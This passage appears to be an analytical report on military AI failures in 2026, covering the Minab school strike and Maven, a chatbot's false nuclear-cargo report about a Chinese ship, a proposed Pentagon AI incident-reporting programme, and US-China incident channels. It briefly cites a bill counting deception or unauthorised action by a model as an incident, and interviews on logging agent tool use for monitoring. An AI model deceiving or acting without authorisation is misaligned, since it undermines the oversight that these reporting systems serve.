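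The evidence for these claims varies in quality:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| A US strike hit the school | UN mission, in an official report |
| The school was separate from the base by about 2017 | Public analyses of satellite images |
| An analyst noted the changes in 2019 | Anonymous sources |
| Planners had too little time | Anonymous officials in the inquiry |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Anonymous officials in the inquiry |
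| Palantir is not responsible for the underlying data | Palantir, in a company statement |
| Humans make the final decision on targets | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Centcom, speaking about its operations in general |
| The incident is still under investigation | A Pentagon spokesperson |

### Outdated data or too much trust in AI?

In March, most accounts blamed people and their records. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They thought the base had probably been on a target list the US had built up over decades, and that analysts had missed the school or failed to record it. CNN's anonymous sources, briefed on early findings, pointed to outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge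 of the strike, told Military Times that the main problem was how close the school was to a military site, not AI.

The September sources cited overreliance on Maven in addition to the outdated record. The two explanations are compatible, since the old record can explain why the school was on the list, and misplaced trust in the software can help explain why nobody removed it. The September sources had taken part in the inquiry, so they were better placed to know what went wrong than the many March sources who were describing how targeting normally works. But they may have had their own reasons to emphasise staff cuts and haste, for which political leaders were responsible.

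Neither account shows that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir says it is not responsible for "identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often come to expect more from them than the contract promises.

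It is also unclear how much of the work a learned model did. Military Times describes Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic that was built into Maven, as ranking targets and drafting legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. If ordinary software copied the old label from the database to the list, the error could have happened without a language model making a mistake.

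Each explanation leads to a different remedy:

| Cause | Possible remedy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated record | Connect the databases, show the date of each entry and recheck old ones | Somebody still has to act on a warning |
| Overreliance on Maven | Tell users what it doesn't check, and test them with planted errors | Busy staff may still trust it |
| Too little time | Strike only targets that staff have checked recently | Commanders may be unwilling to drop the others |
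| No civilian-harm review | Restore the teams and make their review compulsory | The reviewers may consult the same wrong record |

More staff would not have solved the problem if they had started only in the last few days before the attack. If checking a target takes a specialist one hour, a team of ten working ten hours a day would need ten days to check 1,000 targets. But if the list had existed for decades, as Albergotti's sources believed, staff could have checked most of the fixed sites before anyone ordered an attack.

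Palantir has since given Maven a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, according to an anonymous person familiar with the work. The person said the function had already caught some anomalies. But suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have a wrong record and the function flags eight of them. The other two would remain on the list, and could be in more danger than before if staff assumed the software had cleared every target it didn't flag.

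The new function also couldn't have found the 2019 note unless Maven had access to the tool that held it. According to the Decoder, some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps. Such a check could have helped at Minab because it wouldn't have depended on the military's own record.

### Would human approval have been enough?

Cooper has said that AI helps Centcom process large amounts of information and that humans decide what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. Neither statement covers what that person knew. According to The New Indian Express, image specialists, legal advisers and commanders also reviewed the target, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout.

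Adding reviewers helps less if they all rely on the same source. Suppose five people review a target that is actually a school. If they use independent evidence and each has a 50 percent chance of noticing the school, the chance that all five miss it is about 3 percent (0.5^5). If all five consult only the same wrong database entry, they will all miss it.

At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, has warned that people may skip critical review because they trust machine outputs too much. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

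The UN mission similarly found that the US had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes quotes a finding that the crime was making a civilian object the object of an attack, while Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes a finding of indiscriminate attacks. The mission examined two strikes, which may explain the difference. Its finding on verification makes the armed force responsible for checking targets, whatever software it uses.

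US targeting also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Centcom did the vetting.

### The inquiry is still unpublished

The full investigation began in March, and in May Cooper told members of Congress that he was committed to transparency. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its findings (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). CNN reported the same month that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike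 (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

In October, anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the Pentagon would not publish the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's story, adds that the report had been almost finished for months. Democrats then won both houses of Congress and plan to investigate the Pentagon, according to AFP's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure*. They may therefore be able to force the report's release.

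The report does not seem to have come out since the elections. Mehr News' *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, from an Iranian news agency hostile to the US government, reports that the Pentagon still said its investigation was continuing. Publishing the report could settle several open questions, including whether Maven showed the age of the entry, whether staff did the optional vetting, and what Centcom had told them about Maven's checks.

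### The Chinese ship

The second case became public on 18 September, when Lillis and Cohen (2026) described it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on anonymous sources. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, and Centcom did not immediately respond either, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

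In the spring, during the war, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated in the military.

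Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four of CNN's sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source said the false report had "almost started a war". Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after they examined the intelligence more closely and discovered that a chatbot had produced the claim.

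Summaries of CNN's story disagree about how classified intercepts and public information were combined. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed both to the chatbot, while Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* says the chatbot itself combined them. If the chatbot searched for some of the evidence, investigators could not reconstruct the error from a saved copy of the analyst's request alone.

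People had several chances to catch the error before aircraft took off:

| Step | Check that could have caught the error | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst compares the answer with the manifest and the intercepts | The false claim went into the report |
| AI drafts the formal report | A second analyst checks each claim against its source | Unknown whether anyone did |
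| The report circulates | Recipients ask what evidence supports it | Commanders treated it as accurate |
| Forces prepare to board | Planners examine the original intelligence before sending aircraft | Officials looked closely only at the last moment |

The first check would probably have been the easiest, because one person could have made it at a desk without stopping an operation. It might still have failed if the manifest was vague or the analyst did not know enough about nuclear equipment. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, so it is impossible to judge how obvious the mistake should have been.

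The report's standard format probably made the later checks harder. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report looked like any other. A report that gave its source as "chatbot's interpretation of the cargo list, not checked by an analyst" would have prompted questions. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, and others said AI was putting analysts under pressure to work faster. CNN's sources also said the government had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

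Nobody has explained publicly why the last check took place. Officials may always re-examine the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, in which case a planned safeguard worked, though very late. But if the check happened only because one officer was suspicious, the next false report may get through. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says it is also unclear which checks took place before the report reached the boarding force, and whether the analyst knew about the error.

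Even less is known about the follow-up, including whether the military saved the analyst's requests, recorded the event as a near miss, or told everyone who had received the report that it was false. Without a correction, another analyst might later find the report and cite it as evidence. To check other reports written with the same chatbot, investigators would also need to know which one it was. CNN could not determine whether it was a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, but adds that nobody has confirmed its involvement.

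### A true note got lost and a false report spread

In both cases, where the analyst put the information mattered more than its quality. At Minab, an analyst had apparently noticed evidence that the target record was wrong, but the note went into an unconnected tool and did not reach the people planning the strike. The chatbot's false claim about the ship went into a report that commanders were used to reading, and it reached forces that were ready to act on it.

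The two cases seem to need opposite remedies, since an armed force wants warnings like the 2019 note to spread easily and unverified claims like the one about the ship to spread less easily. Simply connecting every tool to the target database could bring in the missing note, but also claims a chatbot made up.

A possible solution is to treat information differently according to what it would lead people to do. A note that a target may be a school could automatically suspend the strike until somebody checks, even if there is little evidence for the note. Before anyone started an operation based on a claim that a ship is a target, a named person would have to confirm the original evidence. An enemy could try to exploit the first rule by painting playgrounds on military bases, so a note should trigger a check rather than permanently protect the site. Checking would also take time, and may be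 impossible if a missile launcher is about to fire. But the Minab site was a fixed building that planners could have checked long before the war.

Officials may also have had more reason, and more time, to re-examine the evidence about the Chinese ship, because boarding it was a single operation that could have led to a confrontation with a nuclear power. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets, and armed forces can't give every target that much attention if they choose to attack 1,000 in a day.

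### Is "AI failure" the right name?

In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (2026), Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, distinguishes bad information from bad systems. He attributes the Minab error to bad information because the database was wrong and a person who consulted it would have reached the same conclusion. He argues that confusing the two leads investigators to blame the wrong people and governments to pay for the wrong reforms. For example, testing a model more thoroughly would not have corrected the school's entry, and better records would not stop a model from drawing a wrong conclusion from accurate ones.

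This distinction is useful, but Santoro wrote in June, before the reports that staff had relied too much on Maven. Those reports suggest a third kind of problem, in which the data are wrong, the software works as its maker intended, and users believe it checks something it doesn't. Santoro wants every investigation to examine both the data and the system. The Minab inquiry would also have to establish what users expected Maven to do and where those expectations came from.

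Albergotti's argument that humans were to blame has a similar limit. He thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a deeper look at satellite images or an internet search could have found the school. That may be true of a system set up to run those checks, but it is a less convincing defence of the system Centcom used, which reportedly recommended the site without running them.

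Whether Maven's recommendation was an AI failure depends on what staff could reasonably expect of the software. If Palantir had made clear that it did not check the age of intelligence, Maven probably worked as intended. If Centcom's trainers had taught staff that it would flag old records, its failure to do so was an AI failure, though the trainers would be partly at fault. Minab may still count as an AI incident if a wrong recommendation from Maven's AI contributed to the deaths. This classification does not excuse anyone who should have verified the target.

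The name fits the first step of the ship case better, because an analyst could reasonably expect a chatbot not to turn ordinary cargo into nuclear components. It would fit less well if the intercepts were wrong or ambiguous, since the chatbot might then have repeated a mistake already in the intelligence. Some of the coverage calls the error a "hallucination", which implies that the chatbot invented the claim, but outsiders can't check this without the original material. People were also responsible for sending out an unchecked report and acting on it. Since they stopped before anyone was hurt, the event as a whole was a near miss.

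### How often do such errors occur?

Two cases are too few to answer this question. Santoro calls this the denominator problem, because there is almost no system for comparing how often AI harms happen with how often they could have happened. If Minab was the only wrong target among 1,000 on the first day, the error rate was 0.1 percent. If 19 others were also wrong, but were empty buildings that no journalist visited, the rate was 2 percent. We can't tell from the public evidence which is true.

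The same applies to chatbots. One source told CNN that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies but didn't say how many. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff used GenAI.mil in five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led to a serious false report, 30 million prompts would produce 30 of them, and the public might hear about one or none.

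Leaks are also a biased sample. Sources are more likely to tell journalists about 123 dead children or a near confrontation with China than about a mislabelled shed, so the known cases are probably much more dramatic than the typical error. The amount of coverage also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Many news outlets described the Chinese ship, but they mostly repeated CNN, and most of the September articles on Minab repeated Bloomberg, so their agreement doesn't confirm either story.

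Counting civilian deaths would not solve the problem. The letter from Crow's office also covers a strike on 1 September that killed five people at a wedding in Kuhestak. According to the Washington Post, which the letter cites, US aircraft aimed six weapons at a nearby communications complex and one missed. A count of deaths would include this strike, which could have happened without AI, but would leave out the Chinese ship.

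The cases also can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate than before. The Decoder reports that US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. To tell whether Maven has changed the error rate, researchers would need to compare wrong targets per 1,000 strikes in campaigns with and without it, and allow for differences in speed, staffing and the kind of target.

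## What would a dedicated reporting system for military AI do?

Researchers cannot compare error rates unless somebody collects the errors, and no US government programme does this comprehensively for AI. The House of Representatives has proposed one for the Pentagon in its version of the defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets policy for the armed forces. The proposal is Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft of the bill (H.R. 8800) from May 2026. It would require the Secretary of Defense to set up a single programme to collect reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities from the whole department, look for patterns and get the faults repaired.

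### What the House proposal would require

A "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system does at least one of four things:

- It causes unintended operational, safety or security harm.
- It operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails.
- It materially degrades performance or reliability on a real mission or in a realistic test.
- It operates in a way that could foreseeably have led to significant unintended harm.

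The last item includes near misses. The draft also covers vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that could affect a mission, create a safety risk or allow tampering, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, an engineer who finds that a recogniser confuses two kinds of vehicle in snow could report it before a crew encounters the problem.

Reports would go to an official chosen by the Secretary. The official would put them into a standard form, study trends, send out alerts, and decide whether each case needs a response across the department, within one programme or only locally. For department-wide and programme-level cases, the official would coordinate whatever responses the Secretary considers appropriate, such as repairs, new tests or limits on use. A department-wide case would also need a written corrective action plan, and someone would have to confirm that its measures were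 in place before units continued using the system.

This duty is stronger than the one Directive 3000.09 imposes after an individual failure, but it has two weaknesses. The rule requires someone to confirm that the measures are in place but not that they work, so a software patch that doesn't fix the fault could satisfy it. And because only a department-wide rating stops the use of a system, an official who needs an air-defence system during a war has a reason to rate its fault as a matter for one programme.

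Members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could all make a protected disclosure, which means the department could not retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith "on the basis of that report alone". In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, the law firm Wiley warns that this may protect contractors less than they hope. Suppose a supplier reports that its recogniser misses vehicles in heavy rain, and the Army then cancels the contract. The Army can reply that it cancelled because of the fault, not the report. It would be hard to write a rule against this, since no army should have to keep buying a faulty product because its maker reported the fault.

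The protection also covers only retaliation by the department, so an engineer sacked by a subcontractor for reporting a fault would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

### What the draft leaves open

The Secretary must "require prompt reporting", but the draft does not define harm or specify who must report, by what deadline, or what happens to someone who does not report. Its definition of AI comes from a 2020 law and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. On a broad reading, this would include the rule-based software that classified aircraft for Patriot crews in 2003.

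The programme must also have a way to get logs, system data and information about the model in time to analyse a failure. This could bring together the evidence held by the supplier and the armed force. But the draft doesn't cover cases where a supplier's existing contract gives the department no right to the data.

The draft does not give the official in charge of the reporting system a rank, staff, budget or guarantee of independence. Section 1512 of the draft requires the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to build a process for getting new AI systems onto its platforms within 30 days of their public release. If the Secretary also put this officer in charge of the reporting system, the same person would be responsible for deploying AI systems quickly and for deciding which faults were serious enough to stop deployment.

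Another part of the draft, Section 1513, would have the department update its policies on autonomous weapons and extend them to software that recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force. The policies would then cover ranking software on a staff officer's computer, which Directive 3000.09 seems to leave out.

Congress's defence committees would receive an annual report from 2027 to 2031, unclassified but with a classified annex if necessary. It would give the number of reports submitted to the system in each category and summarise trends and corrective actions. Congress could usefully add the share of submitted reports that led to a verified repair, because nobody can currently calculate it.

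### Three invented events

In one hypothetical case, nobody has updated a map, so a route-planning program sends a fuel convoy towards a bridge that engineers closed a month ago. The lead driver sees the barrier and stops. The draft definition covers this incident because a convoy driving at night without lights might not have stopped in time. It applies whether the program or the map was at fault, so the unit can report the event before that is settled. Maven's recommendation of the school at Minab would probably qualify too, even if the software worked as Palantir intended.

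In the second case, an attack drone destroys an inflatable tank. It did what its makers built it to do, and the army would have lost the drone in any attack. A single hit on a decoy is probably not an incident under any of the four headings. But if the enemy has discovered that the drone is more likely to attack decoys with a small heater inside, the drone has an exploitable weakness, which the draft covers. Each crew sees only its own hit, so somebody has to collect the hits to discover the weakness, and no one has a duty to report them.

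The third is an officer who asks a chatbot to rank five houses where a militia leader may be hiding, although his headquarters approved it only for summarising documents. The chatbot ranks the right house first and nobody gets hurt. Whether the system "operated outside approved guardrails" is debatable, because the officer broke the limit and the chatbot only answered his question. A report would still be useful, since the next answer may be wrong. But the officer would be confessing to misuse, and his superiors could punish him for that without punishing him for reporting it. He will probably keep quiet unless the department promises to overlook honest first mistakes, as civil aviation does.

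### Where the bill stands

The House passed its bill on 22 July 2026 with the reporting programme in it, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Amendments may have changed the wording since May. MeriTalk gives the vote as 219 to 206, but Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* gives it as 216 to 212.

The Senate's armed services committee approved its own version in June. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* mentions that version's plan to deploy AI agents across the department but no incident programme, though a short summary could easily omit one. The full Senate has not debated the bill. A vote to begin debate failed in July because Democrats objected to the level of spending and to the war with Iran.

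Committee staff began merging the two versions in September anyway. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reported on 17 November that the committees' leaders had not yet met to negotiate. The firm still thought the bill would probably become law, after negotiators remove or change some of the House's more partisan provisions. The AI programme isn't on the firm's list of major disputes, so it is unlikely to hold up the bill, but negotiators could also drop the programme without attracting much attention.

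On 3 December, John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, took the first procedural step towards a large bill that would fund the government and might also include the defence bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). He hoped to publish the text that weekend. The main remaining dispute was over a ban on funding offensive operations against Iran (Jewish Insider, 2026, *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding*). No final text was public as of 4 December, so it was unclear whether the bill still included the reporting programme.

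### Rival definitions

Two other American bills cover AI incidents differently. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Kirsten Gillibrand, focuses mainly on security. Its "covered incidents" include theft of a model, foreign spying, corrupted training data and tampering with the supply chain. The term also covers worrying behaviour that the Pentagon did not already know about, such as deception or unauthorised action by a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require certain civil developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce.

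The table applies two of these definitions, and a count of actual harm only, to the three invented events and a theft.

| Event | House defence bill | Gillibrand's bill | Actual harm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy stops at a closed bridge | Incident | Probably not covered | Not counted |
| Drone destroys a decoy | Vulnerability, if there is a pattern | Unclear | Probably not counted |
| Chatbot gives a right answer to a forbidden question | Probably an incident | Probably not covered | Not counted |
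| A spy copies the model | Probably only a vulnerability | Incident | Depends on what the spy does with it |

The House text fits the theft poorly because it defines an incident by what the AI system does, and a person carried out the whole theft. Gillibrand's definition would miss most ordinary errors, but her bill would require logs good enough for an investigation, and a written account of known limitations and failure modes, before the Pentagon could use AI for purposes such as supporting lethal targeting. A reporting programme would depend on these records, so the two bills would work better together than separately.

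Sidhu and colleagues found the same problem in civil schemes. The choice of definition can greatly change the totals. Suppose an army has 3 fatal AI incidents in a year and 40 separate near misses, and one bad update also sends 40 drones off course without harm. It could truthfully report 3 incidents if it counted only fatal ones, 44 if it included the near misses and counted the update once, or 83 if it counted each drone separately. If it changed its definition between two years, comparing the totals would not show whether its systems had become safer.

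### What aviation does

The House draft calls for a programme that uses practices from safety reporting and the disclosure of software weaknesses. The best-known safety model began after one airline's warning didn't reach the others. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance to descend and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

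The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted American pilots to report near misses, but they were reluctant to confess to the agency that licenses them and could suspend them. So since 1976 the space agency NASA has received the reports on the FAA's behalf. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller describes what happened. Analysts read the report and may telephone the author with questions. They then remove the author's name, return it with a dated receipt, and put the anonymous account in a public database. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA and others who can correct it.

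The FAA usually waives the penalty for someone who broke a rule unintentionally if they can show a receipt for their report, filed it within ten days, and had not broken the rules in the previous five years. This doesn't apply to crimes or accidents, which other investigators handle. By waiving a few penalties, the FAA learns about mistakes it would never have discovered otherwise.

NASA can't order anyone to repair anything. Because people choose what to report, the number of reports also doesn't show how often a mistake happens. A rise might mean that mistakes have become more common or that people have become more willing to report them.

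### What the other models do

Vulnerability disclosure deals with weaknesses that outsiders find in software. A researcher tells the owner privately, the owner checks and repairs the fault, and the researcher publishes the details afterwards. Many researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish once it passes, even if the owner has done nothing. Known weaknesses get public ID numbers so that companies and agencies can tell when they are dealing with the same one. The Pentagon has accepted such reports about its public websites since 2016 and promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules.

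A shared number for each flaw would be especially useful for military AI. In the earlier example, four offices each held a report on the same flaw in version 4.2 of a recogniser. If the first office had given the flaw a number, the others could have found its report by searching for the software version and then used the same number.

Anyone can submit a news story or other public account to the AI Incident Database, where editors check it and group accounts of the same event under one entry. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is more automated, using software to search the news in several languages, select stories that seem to involve AI and sort them into events. The main advantage of both is that they do not need the cooperation of the organisation that made the mistake. But they can record only what becomes public. Automatic sorting can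 also classify the same facts in two ways, as the two labels for the Anduril story showed.

Secrecy affects these features differently:

| Feature | Does it survive military secrecy? |
|---|---|
| A receiver who can't punish the author | Yes, if the receiver has security clearance and is outside the author's chain of command |
| Removing names | Partly, since readers may still recognise the crew |
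| A common number for each flaw | Yes, on classified networks |
| A public database | No, though allies and other units could use a restricted one |
| Publication after a deadline | Mostly no |
| Collecting news stories | Yes, but only for events that leak |

Reports are harder to anonymize in armed forces because the groups are smaller. A report from "an airline pilot approaching Denver" could come from thousands of people. But if only 12 crews fly a certain drone and just one of them was in the north that week, a report that mentions snow identifies the crew that wrote it. The receiver could give such details only to the engineers who need them, but other readers would then not learn about the snow, which may have caused the failure.

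A publication deadline gives a company a reason to act on a researcher's warning, because its customers will read about the fault in three months. A programme office that receives a secret report faces no such pressure, so a military system would need a substitute, such as a rule that sends every serious fault left unrepaired after 90 days to a more senior official.

If the Pentagon fields commercial chatbots soon after their public release, outside researchers can test nearly the same product and publish what they find, which they can't do with the software in a missile.

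### Would the reports cost more than they are worth?

Any reporting duty takes time from people who have little to spare. If 40 drones each raise 200 alerts a day and 1 percent are wrong, crews would have 80 errors to report daily. At ten minutes each, that is more than 13 hours of work a day, and crews would soon stop reporting. But if the software automatically recorded each alert that crews rejected, and someone wrote one weekly report on the pattern, the work might take an hour or two. The time required is therefore a good objection to reporting every error by hand, but a much weaker objection to reporting patterns and serious cases.

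Delay is a more serious problem for systems that a department-wide rating would suspend. As the air-defence example showed, taking a faulty system out of use can kill more people than leaving it on. The draft appears to make no exception for such cases, though "mitigation measures" could include something quick, such as a radio check before firing. The final law could include an explicit exception and require a written reason for using it.

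Wiley also suggests that suppliers may hesitate to share unfinished models if every weakness in them becomes reportable. This is plausible, since early models have many faults and competitors would want to know about them. Nobody has evidence of how many suppliers would hold back, and the Pentagon now has several to choose from, so a firm that withheld its models could lose business to one that didn't. The Pentagon could reduce suppliers' concern by keeping reports on prototypes out of decisions about future contracts. But exempting prototypes altogether would be a mistake if military personnel were already using them in exercises, as the Navy did with the drone boats.

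Wiley calls the definitions "incredibly broad", and in one respect they have to be, because a narrow definition would have left out the convoy at the bridge and perhaps the case of the Chinese ship. The difficulty comes from making it compulsory to report everything a broad definition covers. In aviation, operators must report accidents, while reports of lesser mistakes to NASA are voluntary and confidential. The Pentagon could likewise require reports of deaths, attacks on the wrong target and operations called off at the last moment, and invite reports of everything else.

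Another worry is that an enemy could steal the database. A central list of the conditions in which each American weapon fails would give an enemy much of what it needed to defeat those weapons. Large collections of secrets have been stolen before. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had taken the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

The same information already exists in hazard logs, test reports and suppliers' files. Some of these are probably less well protected than a central database would be, but a thief would have to find and combine them. One compromise is to keep only the software version, type of failure and severity in the central record, and leave the video and exact conditions with the programme office. Analysts could still see that six units had reported false targets from version 4.2 and ask for the details, but they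 would be slower to notice that two different systems had failed in the same kind of fog.

The best-supported objection to a reporting system is that nobody will act on the reports. The Pentagon's log of cyber incidents was compulsory, but GAO found that most entries lacked basic information. The House draft requires no response to local cases and lets the Secretary decide what response is appropriate for more serious ones. Crews who report several faults and hear nothing will probably stop reporting them. It would take little effort to send each person who files a report a short reply with the fault's reference number and what has happened to it. Congress could also ask for the age of the oldest unrepaired serious fault, a figure that is hard to make look better than it is.

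These objections are better arguments for starting small than for having no system, since the present arrangement is also burdensome, with several offices investigating the same flaw separately. The department could begin with target recognition and intelligence chatbots, run the programme for a year, and count how many reports led to a repair and how many hours they took.

### Could rival states tell each other about failures?

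A national database would not help when one state's AI failure looks like an attack to another. The United States and the Soviet Union had a comparable problem with ordinary ships, whose crews followed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and made mock attacks. In May 1967 the US destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It set rules of conduct but did not limit how many ships either side could have or where they could sail. Ships had to stay clear enough to avoid collisions, and crews could not simulate attacks on the other side's ships by aiming weapons at them, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Each side gave notice of dangerous exercises, told the other about collisions and damage through naval attachés, and sent officers to an annual meeting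 to discuss complaints.

The rules worked without inspections because each crew could see whether the other was following them. Naval officers also dealt with most complaints privately, so neither government had to defend its captains in public. The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the Soviet government objected to the American ships' route.

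*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed an equivalent for autonomous systems. Its "autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for how such systems behave near other states' forces, and could include a hotline and notice of deployments in disputed areas. Its main attraction is that it would regulate behaviour that outsiders can see. No state will let a rival inspect its software, and even if one did, the inspector could not easily predict from the code what a drone would do.

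Suppose a rule requires uncrewed boats to stay at least 500 metres from crewed warships. A captain can measure the distance with radar without knowing whether a person or a program is steering. If a boat comes within 200 metres, its owner has broken the rule whether the cause was an order, a bug or jamming, so the owner gains less by blaming the software for a deliberate provocation. The captain still has to decide what to do about the boat, and a hotline is useful only if someone at the other end can find out within minutes whether their side has lost control of it.

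Such an agreement would do little about software that gives advice. People on the Chinese ship would have seen aircraft and an armed boarding party, but they could not have seen the chatbot's false report. A rule about safe distances does not cover a boarding that a government has ordered because it believes something untrue.

### The American–Chinese channel

Governments need a way to talk to each other in such a case. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

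The two governments describe the arrangement differently. According to the United States, both sides agreed to the term "super intelligence". China replied only that it valued the American use of the term, and its statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as reported in The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference may be mostly branding, but it could matter if one side thinks the channel is for future systems of extraordinary ability and the other thinks it also covers a lost drone or a chatbot's mistake. The public announcements don't seem to settle which events either side should report, how quickly, or whether military incidents count.

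There seems to be no public record of the channel being used, and it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Governments may keep successful calls secret, so the lack of a record doesn't prove that the channel has failed. The channel may be the only arrangement between the two countries made specifically for AI incidents, because the 2023 Political Declaration does not require states to tell each other about failures, and China has not endorsed it.

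The system could carry three kinds of message, which differ in how much they reveal. "This was not an attack" reveals nothing technical. "We have grounded all drones of this type" reveals a little more, but the other side can partly check it by watching whether the drones stay on the ground. "The recogniser fails in fog" would be valuable to an enemy, so no armed force is likely to send it. If aircraft had reached the Chinese ship before anyone discovered the mistake, an American official could have sent the first kind of message, saying that the operation rested on an error and the aircraft were turning back, without mentioning a chatbot.

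China might not have believed him, and a government can also refuse to answer. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The American and Soviet navies met every year to discuss minor complaints, so the officers knew each other and had some practice judging each other's explanations. Officials using the new channel could get similar practice from small cases, such as a survey drone that drifts off course and lands on the wrong side of a boundary.

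## How much has been studied directly, and how reliable is it?

Little published research is based on asking testers, crews and suppliers how they handle AI failures now, though anyone designing a reporting system or a hotline would want to know this. The closest studies used interviews with testing experts, audits of purchases and surveys of AI companies, but dealt with failures only in passing.

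### Interviews with testers and officials

A search of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, for interview studies since 2024 turned up one close to this topic. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports a dozen interviews from July and August 2026 with people working in operational testing, defence purchasing, the evaluation of advanced AI, and military AI policy. The researchers asked how testers check AI systems today, where these methods fall short for AI agents, and how systems are monitored in service.

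The researchers chose the twelve interviewees through personal contacts, so a different dozen might have given quite different answers. They used the interviews to interpret public documents, which is reasonable, but the interviews don't show how many organisations log failures. One interviewee described efforts to record everything an agent does, including which tools it picks and in what order, and to check the log against preset rules. The interviewees spoke anonymously, so readers can't tell whether this happened in an armed force or a company.

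Most of the study's evidence comes from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, in which the researchers found 240 testing practices. They counted a practice if a document described it in enough detail, whether or not anyone carries it out. They acknowledge that classified programmes and the unwritten skills of people on test ranges may already fill some of the gaps they identify.

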